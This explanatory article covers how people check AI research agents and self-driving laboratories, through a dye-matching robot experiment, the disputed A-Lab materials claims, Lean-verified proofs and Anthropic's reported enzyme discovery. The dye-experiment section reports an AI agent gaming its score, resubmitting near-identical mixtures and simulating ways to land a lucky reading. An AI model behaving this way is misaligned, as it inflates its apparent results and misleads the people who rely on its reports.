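# Oversight of AI systems that design experiments and draw scientific conclusions

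## How AI systems came to run research, and the checks science relies on

An AI research agent is a system built on a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, that carries out several steps of a research project by itself. It uses tools to write and run code, search databases and, in some laboratories, send commands to instruments. Such agents now choose hypotheses, run experiments, analyse data and draft papers. Oversight of them covers whatever people do to find out whether the claims are true and the work was safe, from reading a manuscript closely to repeating an experiment in the laboratory. Science had such checks before machines ran experiments, and they rely on assumptions about human researchers that do not always hold for agents.

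### The research loop

Experimental research runs in a cycle called the research loop. A researcher forms a hypothesis, designs an experiment to test it, runs the experiment, analyses the measurements, draws a conclusion and starts again with a better hypothesis. A person, a conventional program or an agent can do almost any of these steps, and an experiment with food colouring shows how the steps can be divided among them.

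Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, set a commercial laboratory robot to copy a coloured liquid. They prepared red, yellow and blue dye from grocery-store food colouring, then made three random mixtures and measured them as targets. In each round, the robot pipetted the three dyes and water into a small well, always 250 microlitres in total, and an instrument measured how much light the mixture absorbed at three wavelengths. If x is the four volumes, S(x) the three readings they produce and y the target's readings, the task was to make the distance ‖S(x) − y‖ as small as possible. Each of the six runs lasted 48 rounds, about four hours, without human intervention.

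In three of the runs, a program chose each new mixture by Bayesian optimisation. It began with 12 random mixtures and fitted a statistical model to the readings. The model predicted the reading for any untried mixture and estimated how uncertain that prediction was. The program then picked the mixture with the largest expected improvement on the best so far, a rule that favours both promising mixtures and poorly explored ones. It refitted the model after every reading. In the other three runs, an agent running on Claude Opus 5 chose the mixtures. Qin and colleagues showed it the past inputs and outputs labelled only x and y, so that it could not draw on what it knew about colour, and let it run Python code. The agent first tried equal parts of everything, then each liquid alone, and then fitted curves of its own choice.

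| Step | In the dye experiment | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Match the readings of a target mixture | People |
| Hypothesis | A model of how the volumes affect the readings | Program or agent |
| Design | The next four volumes | Program or agent |
| Execution | Pipetting, mixing, measuring | Robot, with dyes that people had prepared |
| Analysis | Distance from the target, updated model | Program or agent |
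| Conclusion | Whether a reading fell within the instrument's error | People |
| Report | The paper | People |

The agent hit its three targets after 10, 23 and 11 rounds. The Bayesian program needed 21 and 34 rounds for the first two targets and never reached the third. One run per target and method is weak evidence for ranking the methods, and Qin and colleagues say that a firmer conclusion may need more experiments. The change to the set-up was small, since the agent replaced only one component of a working loop. Its three runs cost a total of $20.83 in model fees.

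In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, Ross King (2026), who led the early work on robot scientists, proposes a six-level scale, from 0 to 5, for how much of the loop people have handed over. The dye experiment fits level 3, because the system closes the loop itself but people fix the question, the permitted actions and the limits. A level 4 system would also pose subsidiary questions and communicate its conclusions. The scale measures only human intervention, so a level 5 system could still produce trivial or wrong results.

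### From Adam to agents that work for days

Machines ran full cycles of hypothesis and experiment well before language models did. Adam, a robotic laboratory whose discoveries King's group reported in 2009, looked for the genes that encode yeast enzymes nobody had yet matched to a gene. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes how Adam took the gene for the same enzyme in other organisms and searched yeast for the most similar one. Adam then grew a yeast strain that lacked the candidate gene, with and without a nutrient that should matter if the guess was right, and compared its growth with that of ordinary yeast. Adam confirmed 12 of its 20 hypotheses. People verified three conclusions by hand and found support for six more in the literature.

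They also found that Adam had mistakenly credited one gene with producing the enzyme glutaminase. The gene has a regulatory role that could explain the same growth pattern, but Adam's model of yeast could not represent this kind of regulation. The mistake was not apparent from the growth data, so finding it took people with knowledge from outside the model.

Adam's successor Eve, which screened potential drugs, set the pattern for the self-driving laboratory, in which software chooses the next experiment and automated equipment carries it out. Bayesian optimisation is the most widely used way to make that choice, according to *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs* (Torresi and Friederich, 2025). The A-Lab in Berkeley, which makes inorganic materials, became the best-known self-driving laboratory in 2023. From 2024, systems such as The AI Scientist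 ran machine-learning experiments and wrote papers about them. By late 2026, agents could keep working for days. In September, Anthropic announced that dozens of Claude agents had spent 11 days turning the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of code that a computer can check, according to the Korean news site mt.co.kr (2026).

### How a result can fail

Fabrication means reporting a result or an experiment that does not exist, such as a 49th dye mixture that the robot never made, though some studies use the word more broadly. Misattribution means reporting a real number that came from a different experiment, metric or run than the one named in the paper. Fabricated, misattributed and honest results look the same in a paper. To tell them apart, someone has to trace the number back to the run and data that produced it, using a recorded link called the result's provenance.

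Data leakage occurs when a system gets information it should not have, so its score overstates what it can do. Leakage was a clear risk in the dye experiment because the project's code repository held the readings from earlier runs. Qin and colleagues ran the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, where it could not access those readings.

Overclaiming means drawing a stronger conclusion than the evidence supports. For the second dye target, the program's best mixture and the agent's gave similar readings at the three wavelengths, but their colours looked different. It is true that the agent matched three absorbance readings, but saying that it matched the colour would have been an overclaim. Checking the data for errors would not have revealed this.

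The agent also engaged in p-hacking on a small scale, which means trying many analyses or experiments and reporting only those that look favourable. Once it had reduced the error to the level of measurement noise, it repeatedly submitted near-identical mixtures so that a lucky reading might beat its best score. On the third target, it ran simulations to find the best way to get a lucky reading, but gained nothing by it. Qin and colleagues describe all this openly. Their main comparison still holds because each run had already reached its target before the repeats began. The smallest error in each run is less reliable because it is the lowest of many noisy readings, which makes the mixture look slightly better than it is.

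P-hacking is named after the p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect. Researchers in many fields call a result significant when p is below 0.05. At that threshold, one in twenty tests where there is no real effect will produce a false alarm.

Suppose an agent tests 20 compounds on yeast and none of them affects growth. Each test has a 0.95 chance of correctly finding nothing. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 20 find nothing is 0.95^20, or about 0.36, so the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. With five compounds it is 23%; with a hundred it is over 99%. A paper about the one compound that "worked" would report a p-value below 0.05, and its arithmetic would be correct. Statisticians call this the problem of multiple comparisons. The simplest remedy divides the threshold by the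 number of tests: 0.05/20 is 0.0025, which brings the overall risk back to just under 5%. (Twenty analyses of the same data overlap, so the uncorrected risk there is usually lower than 64%, though still well above 5%.)

The remedy depends on knowing that there were 20 attempts, which a reader who has only the finished paper does not know. That number is in the run log, the full record of what an agent did, including abandoned experiments, code and intermediate outputs. Machine learning has a similar problem called post-hoc selection, in which a researcher or an agent runs several experiments, looks at the final test score of each, and only then decides which one to report. Speed makes both problems worse, because an agent can make 20 attempts in the time a person needs for one. The way models interpret results may also make them worse. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), which draws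 on four attempts at autonomous research, warns that language models tend to mistake errors for signal and to be too enthusiastic about middling results. It recommends working from the raw logs instead of the model's account of them.

A less visible problem is that outsiders cannot check some claims, whether or not they are true. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 24 automated research systems, most of them in machine learning, and recorded what each had made public. Code was available for 83%, but only 38% had released the execution traces or the random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's chance choices) that an outsider needs to reproduce a particular run. The sample is small, but whether a file is public is fairly easy to establish, and the two coders agreed on it more often than on the survey's categories that required more judgment.

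An unsafe protocol is a separate problem from all of these. It is a set of instructions that would injure someone, wreck equipment or release something harmful if a person or robot followed it, though the science in it may be sound. A false sentence in a paper can be corrected later, but as King points out, a wrong command to a laboratory can break instruments, use up scarce material or create an immediate hazard.

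### Three checks and the people they assume

For a result to be reproducible, somebody else must be able to repeat the work and get the same result, which takes the method, the materials, time and a reason to do it. In principle automation helps, because a computer that controls every step can also record every step. Adam's records linked more than 10,000 elements of its research in a tree ten levels deep. The kind of reproduction that takes the least effort is a rerun check, which executes the code or recomputes the result from the deposited data. This is good at catching made-up and misplaced numbers, but it also repeats any flaws in the method. That is one reason King wants other laboratories to reproduce results with their own equipment and software.

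Peer review relies on an author who can answer questions. Before publication, other researchers in the field read the manuscript and ask, for example, why the analysis leaves out a sample or why the paper doesn't report the usual metric. Most reviewers read only the text, without running code or inspecting data, so they depend heavily on the author's answers. If an agent did the work, the person who signs the paper may have seen only the final output. Ding and colleagues cite a software development experiment that suggests how much this matters. People supervised a coding agent while seeing only its visible output, and no task fully succeeded, because the bugs were in the program's inner logic. Feedback based on the code itself got the work progressing again. Refereeing a paper differs from writing software, but an author who saw only the final output likewise can't vouch for the steps that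 produced it.

Laboratory safety assumes that a trained person is present and can stop the work. Four hours of unattended work with food colouring endangers nobody, but other laboratories also run without people. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that at the A-Lab, a jammed rack or spilled sample at night halts the robots and alerts a graduate student, who can log in from bed and look through the cameras. This works for faults that the equipment can detect, but a dangerous instruction that the robots could carry out normally would not trigger that kind of alert.

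"A human in the loop" can also mean different things. According to *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a system can be just as autonomous when a person watches it and can press the emergency stop, but it is less autonomous when a person must approve routine physical steps before they happen. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) rejects full autonomy as an unacceptable operational risk at large national facilities shared by many research groups, because failures there are expensive and every user brings a different experiment.

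### What a check costs in different fields

Of the strong checks on research, formal proof checking in mathematics now takes the least effort. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that verifies every logical step of a proof written in a formal language. On 20 November 2026 the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about a function that encodes the prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that there was no paper to referee, only a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code.

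The certification came about a day later, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It rests on four checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code is exactly the library's statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof.

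People still have to judge whether a formal statement means what it should. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, shows a line of code that appears to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Someone who knows Lean spots this quickly, but errors are harder to find in statements that rest on thousands of lines of definitions. "Checked in Lean" can also mean that less was checked than a reader expects. In October 2026 OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code attached, and in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said it did. Checking a proof can also take a lot of computing power. The 13-million-line proof of Fermat's theorem was too much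 for the blogger's own computer and compiled only on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

A computational result can be checked by running the computation again, provided the code, data and random seeds are available. This takes few resources in much of machine learning, and *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) considers heavier automation easier to defend there because experiments are cheap and feedback is fast. A successful rerun is still weaker evidence than a proof checked in Lean, since a wrong method can produce the right number.

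Checking results is slow and expensive when it requires wet-lab work, the handling of liquids, cells and materials at a bench. Even with food colouring, the agent took 19 seconds to choose a mixture and the robot took about four and a half minutes to make and measure it. A typical Adam experiment ran for four days. Repeating someone else's result means obtaining fresh material and often waiting weeks. Some tests take far longer. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that a crop bred for drought needs one or more growing seasons, and that a new drug proposed by an agent may need a decade of trials. Over time, reading a human genome has become cheaper by several orders of magnitude, while the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a drug has roughly doubled every nine years.

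Expensive tests do not always give a clear answer either. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that biomedical tests are slow and costly, and that each gives only part of the information. Yet the cheap substitutes are weak. Ding and colleagues rank checks by how hard they are to pass without being right: proof assistants come first, then tests that execute code, then physical experiments and simulators, with human experts well below and a model's own judgment last. A physical experiment may cost more than the original discovery, while an LLM judge, a language model that grades or reviews work, costs very little but belongs at the bottom of the ranking. Outside mathematics, according to *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (2026), researchers can tell a supported answer from an invented one only by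 redoing the work. Even when an experiment produces a physical sample, people can disagree about what it is, as they did over the A-Lab's claim to have made new materials.

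## The A-Lab's disputed claim to have made new materials

On 29 November 2023 the journal *Nature* published a paper about the A-Lab, the self-driving laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. According to Chemistry World (2024), the team reported that the A-Lab had worked by itself for 17 days, run 21 experiments a day and made 41 of the 58 new inorganic compounds it attempted (71%). Within days Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, was pointing out problems on social media. Palgrave and six colleagues later concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials, and in 2026 the Berkeley team corrected the paper. The critics accepted the A-Lab's measurements as real but disagreed with the team about what the powders were and whether anyone had made them before.

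### How the A-Lab picked and made its targets

The A-Lab used several specialised programs rather than a single AI research agent. According to Berkeley Lab, it had three robot arms, eight furnaces and about 200 starting powders.

The targets came from the Materials Project, a public database that includes many crystals nobody has made. A quantum-mechanical calculation estimates the energy of each crystal. If no mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition has a lower energy, the crystal should be stable and therefore worth trying to make. The team chose targets that the database marked as "theoretical", meaning they were missing from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a standard catalogue of known crystals.

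The recipes in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) came from a model trained on 33,343 synthesis procedures from 24,304 publications. For a magnesium nickel phosphate, MgNi(PO₃)₄, the first recipe combined the most common starting powder for each element. For the second, the model picked the most similar compound that chemists had made from different powders, a barium magnesium phosphate, and replaced the barium carbonate in that compound's recipe with nickel oxide. It based three more recipes on three less similar compounds.

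One robot arm weighed and mixed the powders, another carried them to the furnaces, and a third prepared the product for an X-ray instrument. Software then estimated how much of the product was the target. If the target made up more than half, the A-Lab stopped work on it. Otherwise, an active-learning algorithm, which uses the results so far to choose the next experiment, proposed another recipe.

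The search for a calcium iron phosphate, CaFe₂P₂O₉, shows how this worked. The first four recipes, at 1,100 °C, produced glassy lumps. At 800 °C the same powders all turned into calcium phosphate and iron phosphate, which had almost no tendency to combine because the reaction would release only 8 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom. The algorithm therefore searched for a route that avoided this pair. It tried an iron oxide and a phosphate powder that it had not yet tested together. These formed a different intermediate compound, which would release about ten times as much energy in reacting to form the target. At 1,000 °C, 75% of the product was the target compound.

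Every step after heating depended on identifying the product correctly. Wrongly recording a success would end the search for a way to make that target, and any misidentified product would give the algorithm false information about which powders react to form which products.

### Reading a diffraction pattern

When X-rays strike a crystal, they scatter off its regular layers of atoms and reinforce one another only at certain angles. Bragg's law gives those angles:

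λ = 2d sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength of the X-rays, d is the distance between layers, and θ is the angle at which the rays meet them. For a powder, the instrument records a graph of intensity against angle, with peaks where the law holds. The positions of the peaks depend on the distances between layers. Their heights depend on which atoms are where, because atoms with more electrons scatter X-rays more strongly. If the powder contains several substances, the graph is the sum of their patterns.

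To work out what a powder contains, chemists often use a method called Rietveld refinement. They guess which crystals are present, calculate the pattern those crystals would give, and adjust details such as the spacing of the atoms and the share of each substance until the calculated curve lies as close as possible to the measured one. A common score for the fit is

R_wp = √[ Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − cᵢ)² / Σ wᵢyᵢ² ]

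where yᵢ is the measured intensity at the i-th angle, cᵢ is the calculated intensity, and wᵢ is a weight that gives precise readings more influence. A perfect fit scores zero.

In the A-Lab, one program proposed the substances and another did the refinement. Szymanski and colleagues trained the refinement program by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for lowering R_wp in as few steps as possible. They used only eight patterns, all from samples of one compound, a lithium manganese oxide. They then tested the program on three mixtures of two known powders, and it got the proportions about right. This was little preparation for analyzing dozens of complicated compounds drawn from 33 elements.

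A low score also does not prove that the guess was right. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, point out that missing a peak can worsen the score no more than getting peak shapes slightly wrong. The missed peak matters far more to a chemist because it may mean that the sample contains something else or that the whole model is wrong. Different crystals can also give the same powder pattern. An expert therefore looks at the curves, considers whether the chemistry is plausible, and checks whether known substances would explain the pattern as well as the new one.

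### The critics' re-analysis

After Palgrave's first posts, Leslie Schoop, a materials chemist at Princeton, proposed a fuller analysis. Leeman and colleagues, including Palgrave and Schoop, traced the curves from the plots in the paper's supplement and repeated the refinement with the software the A-Lab had used. They admit that tracing gives worse data than the original files and that others could improve on their fits. Simply rerunning the refinement might well have reproduced the published fits, but their re-analysis found more because they also tested whether known compounds could explain the data.

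They looked most closely at 36 syntheses in which the A-Lab had reported that the target made up at least half of the product. In 18, the fit was too poor to identify the powder, and it often missed strong peaks. In 24, the predicted crystal was an ordered version of a compound already known in a disordered form, and the data gave no evidence of the order. In eight, the team had fitted a different structure from the one it had predicted, and three compounds were already in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database. These categories overlap, and only one of the 36 syntheses had none of these problems.

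Two thirds of the claimed successes depend on the distinction between ordered and disordered crystals. In an ordered crystal, each element has its own positions. In a compositionally disordered one, atoms of different elements sit at random on the same set of positions, as can happen when potassium replaces some of the sodium in table salt. Standard energy calculations handle random arrangements poorly, so the Materials Project contains only ordered ones. If chemists have already made a compound in a disordered form, the ICSD lists that form. The ordered version in the Materials Project then has no match in the ICSD and looks like an undiscovered material. The team's novelty test could therefore pass known compounds as new before any experiment began.

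A zinc nickel antimony oxide, Zn₃Ni₄(SbO₆)₂, is a clear example. The Materials Project predicts a crystal in which nickel and antimony occupy separate positions. Antimony has 51 electrons and nickel 28, so they scatter X-rays very differently, and the calculated pattern of the ordered crystal has a very strong peak at 17.9° that is much weaker in the disordered crystal. The A-Lab's measured pattern has no strong peak there and matches the disordered crystal, which other chemists described in 2003. Leeman and colleagues could fit the pattern with known zinc–nickel–antimony oxides plus two impurities, although they could not tell exactly how much nickel the main oxide contained. The structure in the file that the Berkeley team published with the paper was also disordered. The team had said that it refitted some poor matches with disordered versions of the target, but here the disordered version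 was a compound already in the catalogue.

Other X-ray patterns could not show whether the A-Lab had made a new material or a known one. Tin and antimony have 50 and 51 electrons, so ordered and disordered versions of a lead–tin–antimony oxide produce almost identical patterns. For a magnesium copper vanadate, the deciding peak would have appeared at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's measurements started at 10°. In such cases Leeman and colleagues favour the known material until there is evidence for the new one. They argue that order matters because it can change a material's magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties.

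By their count, the A-Lab had made at most three compounds as predicted, and other researchers had already reported all three. CaFe₂P₂O₉, the phosphate made by the indirect route that the active-learning algorithm found, was probably the closest the A-Lab came to a discovery. It was the only one of the three with convincing data, and the 2023 paper in which mineralogists described it as a new natural mineral came out after the Berkeley team had submitted its own.

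The A-Lab also added the doubtful identifications to its list of learned reactions. The list includes one reaction that forms KMn₃O₆ and another that forms Ba₂ZrSnO₆, and the algorithm treated both as established chemistry. Leeman and colleagues think that the first product was more likely one or more known potassium manganese oxides, and that the second was a mixture of known compounds and leftover starting powder. It is unknown whether these entries led to worse choices later.

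### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, Ceder added evidence that the products contained the right ingredients. Ceder conceded that a person could do a better refinement, but wrote that the objective was "to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve", not what a human could do. The team also argued that quickly showing a substance can be made is useful, because human chemists can then improve the synthesis and study the material in detail. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University who worked on neither paper, told Chemistry World that the approach was very interesting and deserved high-level publication, but agreed that the software had mistaken variants of the same compound for new ones.

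The reply is a fair defence of building the A-Lab, but a weak defence of its count of 41 successes. The software that Palgrave compared to a complete novice decided which syntheses counted as successes, so the success rate could not be more reliable than the software. The critics also rejected the more modest claim, arguing that a pattern does not prove the predicted substance can be made if known compounds explain it equally well.

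In their *Author Correction* (2026), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues wrote that their claims of novelty had been "subject to misinterpretation", and that they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They had also re-analysed the diffraction patterns by hand, and outside reviewers assessed the new analysis. The team reported that the platform had reached the correct conclusion in 36 of its 40 reported successes, while the other four were inconclusive from X-ray diffraction alone. They also removed one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because it had been in the training data by mistake. Leeman and colleagues had traced that composition to a report from 1970.

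The papers give several totals, including 36 for two different counts. The corrected supplement can be used to reconcile them. It lists 57 targets, of which 15 failed. Two of the other 42 succeeded only after people reground one powder and heated the other to a higher temperature. Excluding those two leaves the 40 reported in the correction.

| Count | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 58 | Targets in the original paper (57 once Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ is gone) |
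| 43 | All claimed syntheses, including two with human help |
| 41 | Claimed syntheses by the A-Lab alone |
| 40 | The 41 without Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ |
| 36 in the critique | The 43 without seven in which the target was under half of the product |
| 36 in the correction | The 40 without the four inconclusive ones |

According to the corrected figures, the A-Lab made 36 of its 57 targets, or 63%. That is still a good rate for an autonomous lab if the team's current description of the targets is correct.

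One group confirms 36 of 40 results, whereas another had found that at least 40 of 43 supported the opposite conclusion. Part of the gap comes from differences in data and skill, since people working from the original files can repair a poor automated fit. Much of the rest probably depends on what counts as the target. Many of the disputed syntheses succeeded if a disordered crystal with the right composition counts, but not if only the predicted ordered crystal does.

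Both sides have a point about magnesium nickel oxide, Mg₃NiO₄. In a disordered mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, the spacing of the atoms changes roughly in proportion to the share of nickel. The repeating unit measures 4.214 ångströms in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 in pure nickel oxide (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). The Berkeley team's structure file gives 4.203. The share of nickel is therefore about (4.214 − 4.203)/(4.214 − 4.172), or 26%, close to the quarter that the formula requires, so the powder had the intended composition. But its diffraction pattern lacked a peak near 21.1° that would have shown the predicted order, and chemists have studied disordered mixtures of these two oxides for years. This was one of the two syntheses that needed human help, but the difference between identifying a material correctly and discovering it applies equally to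 automated syntheses.

### How many were new

The correction resolves most of the question about identification, at least for readers who accept the team's re-analysis and the reviewers' judgment of it. It does not specify how many of the 36 compounds were new to science. The original claim is also hard to read as meaning only that the compounds were new to the platform. In a 2023 conference abstract, Ceder described "41 novel compounds" and a new paradigm of autonomous materials discovery. The paper's original title, as cited in conference slides by Berkeley Lab researcher Dartsi (2025), included the phrase "Accelerated Synthesis of Novel Materials". The corrected title uses "inorganic materials" instead.

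A table in the corrected supplement gives a better idea of how much was new. It lists the closest earlier report the team could find for each target, often of a disordered version. Only four of the 42 targets that did not fail have no such report, and the critics had found the evidence inadequate for all four. Three had fits too poor to prove anything. The fourth, a calcium nickel phosphate, had a predicted pattern almost identical to a known nickel phosphate's, so X-rays alone could not show that it contained calcium. The manual re-analysis may have strengthened some of these cases, but on the published evidence the number of new materials is between zero and a handful.

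Nine of the 15 failed targets in the same table had no earlier report. The A-Lab is therefore credited with making 38 of the 44 targets with a known relative (86%) and four of the 13 without one (31%). These numbers are small, and the 42 successes counted here include the two that needed human help and the four that the team now calls inconclusive. Even so, the headline success rate of 71% is a poor measure of how often the A-Lab could make something nobody had made before.

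### What the check took

People outside the project found the problem using only the published plots and their own knowledge of crystals. Palgrave spotted it within days. The group posted a preprint of its critique on 8 January 2024, 40 days after the *Nature* paper, and *PRX Energy* published the final version on 7 March. The A-Lab's experiments had taken 17 days, and the correction came at least 25 months after the original paper.

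That difference in speed weakens the case for self-driving laboratories. Leeman and colleagues warn that if people have to analyse the results, an automated laboratory may be no faster than a traditional one. The A-Lab had alerts for mechanical and communication faults, such as jams and spills, which affected about 3.9% of operations over 2,455 samples, but it had none for wrong identifications.

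The A-Lab now combines X-ray diffraction with energy-dispersive X-ray spectroscopy, which measures how much of each element a sample contains, according to a 2026 talk abstract published by the conference organiser nanoGe. The critics had asked for this kind of measurement. In the original study, the Berkeley team had used the technique on one failed synthesis and found a phosphorus-to-metal ratio of 0.37 instead of the expected 0.66, a sign that part of the phosphate had evaporated in the furnace. The same test could show whether the calcium nickel phosphate contains calcium. It cannot distinguish an ordered crystal from a disordered one, because both contain the same elements in the same proportions. To distinguish them, chemists need careful measurements of peak heights or another technique, such as neutron or single-crystal diffraction. In April 2025, Dartsi's slides still described the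 A-Lab's automated characterisation as "in progress".

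## Claude's enzyme system and the dispute over who discovered it

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, announced that its agents had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The company wrote in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had done this "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected that the finding matched his team's own research, which he said the team had been sharing with Claude, according to *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted in The Irish Times.

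The dispute mixes four questions: whether the pattern is real, whether it is new, who found it, and whether an outsider could check any of this. The A-Lab's critics could work from published plots and a catalogue of known crystals, but here much of the evidence is in private files at Anthropic and in Copenhagen.

### What the agents searched

Cells normally copy DNA into RNA. Enzymes called reverse transcriptases do the opposite, and biologists use them for tasks such as copying RNA in the laboratory and editing genomes. In bacteria, the gene for a reverse transcriptase is often next to a gene for a partner protein and a stretch of DNA that produces RNA but no protein. These neighbouring sequences can help biologists work out what the enzyme does.

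Biologists usually mine DNA databases with programs that look for relatives of known systems and sort them by features chosen in advance. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues argue in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, the technical report behind the announcement, that such programs miss any oddity outside the chosen features. A human expert might notice it, but experts cannot keep up with databases that double every four years. The argument is sound in general, but ART is an imperfect example because a programmer can choose repeats as a feature in advance. Other biologists have found new systems with conventional programs that look for repeats.

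The agents were prompted to find interesting new reverse transcriptases, and surveyed a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), the agents gathered more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. The search used 215.6 million tokens, the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes. That is about 1,100 tokens per enzyme, too few to study the DNA around each one, so code probably did most of the filtering.

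Close reading still mattered at the end. *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (张, 2026), a report for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes how one agent came across a row of evenly spaced repeats in the raw DNA beside an unusual reverse transcriptase. The agent compared the enzyme with known families, counted the repeats, searched the literature and reported the system to people as new. In a remark Anthropic published, the agent called the DNA "spectacular".

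Anthropic named the systems array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ART. Each has a reverse transcriptase, a partner gene of unknown function and a long array of repeating units of about 200 DNA letters. They occur in jumbo phages, viruses that infect bacteria and have unusually large genomes. The layout resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system in which repeats alternate with short pieces of DNA from past invaders. Bacteria copy those pieces into short RNAs, which guide a cutting protein to matching DNA, and biologists have turned this mechanism into a gene-editing tool. Nobody has shown that ART's RNAs act as guides.

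### What people tested at the bench

Anthropic's scientists did the follow-up work in the company's own biology lab in the San Francisco Bay Area. The public had only just learned of the lab through articles such as Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026), which appeared five days before the announcement.

In the main bench experiment, a *Staphylococcus* phage's ART array produced a lot of RNA, in distinct short pieces, when the phage infected bacteria. Recul concludes that the repeats must be used for something, which goes a little too far, because cells also make RNA from DNA with no known function. The separate pieces are a better sign of a function than the RNA alone, because they suggest that something cuts or copies the array unit by unit.

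Yoon and colleagues acknowledge in their report that they "have not shown that the RT [reverse transcriptase] is active", as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) points out. They also acknowledge that they do not know what the system does for the phage.

Anthropic states that the laboratory works only at biosafety levels 1 and 2, the lowest two of four, and handles no pathogens that can infect humans. People do all the bench work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude might one day run the equipment but does not now. Bot Mutiny found no mention of a biosafety committee or an outside audit in the announcement, and no evidence that the laboratory had caused harm or broken a rule. The limits may well be adequate for work on phages, but the only public evidence for them is Anthropic's own statement.

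### How much of the work people did

Anthropic's announcement and its technical report describe the same project somewhat differently, as Bot Mutiny noticed.

| | Announcement | Technical report |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | About 950 | 949 sessions |
| Tokens | 210 million | 215.6 million |
| Duration | 21 hours | 21.5 hours |
| What people did in the search | Wrote the initial prompt | Did not intervene while it ran |
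| What people did afterwards | Laboratory work | Directed further analysis, for which Claude wrote and ran the code |

The differences in the figures are harmless, since loose rounding explains all of them. The difference in the last row matters more. The announcement says the scientists' involvement "was limited to the initial prompt and the lab work", but the technical report describes a second phase, after the agents had delivered their reports to human reviewers, in which the authors directed the analysis. That goes beyond the initial prompt and the lab work, so although the announcement may describe the search accurately, it understates what people contributed to the whole study. Amodei's wording, that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely", fits the technical report better.

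People also made choices before the search began. Yoon and colleagues chose reverse transcriptases as their test case, knowing that these enzymes often have interesting neighbours. An "initial prompt" can also carry a lot of expertise. In an earlier project, described in Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), the prompt ran to roughly 30,000 tokens, about the length of a short book. A long prompt that told the agents to inspect the DNA next to each gene for repeats would leave much less to their judgment than a one-line request for interesting enzymes.

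According to Recul, Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin thinks such systems do "grunt work" well when specialists direct them, and he pointed out that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists. People well able to recognise a promising lead were therefore available to read the 20 reports, and presumably to choose which deserved months of attention, though the biologists' seniority does not show that they steered the search.

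### Whether the pattern is real

A rough calculation suggests that the repeats are not a coincidence, even though an agent that looks at 200,000 enzymes will come across many coincidences. Suppose two units of the array share a run of 30 letters. With four equally likely letters, two random runs of that length match with probability 1/4³⁰, or about one in 10¹⁸. A stretch of 10,000 letters contains about 50 million pairs of positions, so 200,000 such stretches contain about 10¹³. The expected number of chance matches in the entire search is therefore about 0.00001, and a long array would need many matches in a row. Real DNA is less random than this calculation assumes, but the margin is very large.

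Software that assembles genomes from fragments can also misplace repeats, but the RNA from the infected bacteria makes such an error unlikely for the phage the scientists tested. Anyone with the DNA sequence can look for the repeats, and another laboratory could resolve the question by sequencing the phage again and repeating the infection.

The pattern's biological significance is much less certain. Copying errors often duplicate neighbouring stretches of DNA, and the resulting repeats may do nothing. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota told CNN that the results were preliminary and showed neither gene editing nor a mechanism. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thought that the agents had shown real judgment about what mattered in the data, but said that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge.

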